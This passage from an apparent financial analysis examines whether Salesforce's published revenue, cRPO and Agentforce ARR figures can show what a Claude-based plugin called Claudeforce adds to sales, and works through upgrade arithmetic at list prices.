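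The line also covers too many products to show where agents might be replacing people. Salesforce (2026) reduced its revenue reporting to two main categories this year, so growth in Slack could hide a fall in customer support seats. Dina (2026) reports in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* that Salesforce took "Agentforce" off several products in September, so the names may change again.

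Benioff said in December that Salesforce had extended the length of its contracts "across all segments", but there is little sign of this in the contract figures so far. Longer contracts should increase the contracted revenue due more than a year ahead. That revenue was $31.7 billion at the end of October, 5% more than a year earlier, while contracted revenue due within a year grew 14%. Informatica's contracts complicate the comparison, and recently signed contracts may not have had much effect yet.

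### Whether any figure isolates Claudeforce

No published figure shows that Claudeforce has increased Salesforce's revenue. The plugin was in beta for only the last six and a half weeks of the October quarter, and Salesforce spreads subscription revenue over the life of a contract. A team of 100 sellers that moved from the $195 edition to the $550 one would pay an extra $426,000 a year at list price. If it upgraded on 15 September, the first day of the beta, about $54,000 of that would fall in the quarter. More than 1,800 such teams would have had to upgrade that day to add $100 million, or 1% of the quarter's revenue.

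The effect should show up sooner in cRPO, which would include the whole $426,000 as soon as the team signed. About 235 of these teams would add $100 million, but that is only 0.3% of cRPO, and ordinary changes in renewal timing could easily hide it.

Agentforce ARR would have been more useful because it had included Headless 360 since the July quarter, so any charges for the plugin's use of those interfaces should have counted towards it. But it would also have combined revenue from Claude's use with revenue from use by ChatGPT, Copilot and customers' own agents. To show how much revenue Claudeforce brings in, Salesforce would have to publish how many sellers use the plugin and how many of them changed edition to get it.
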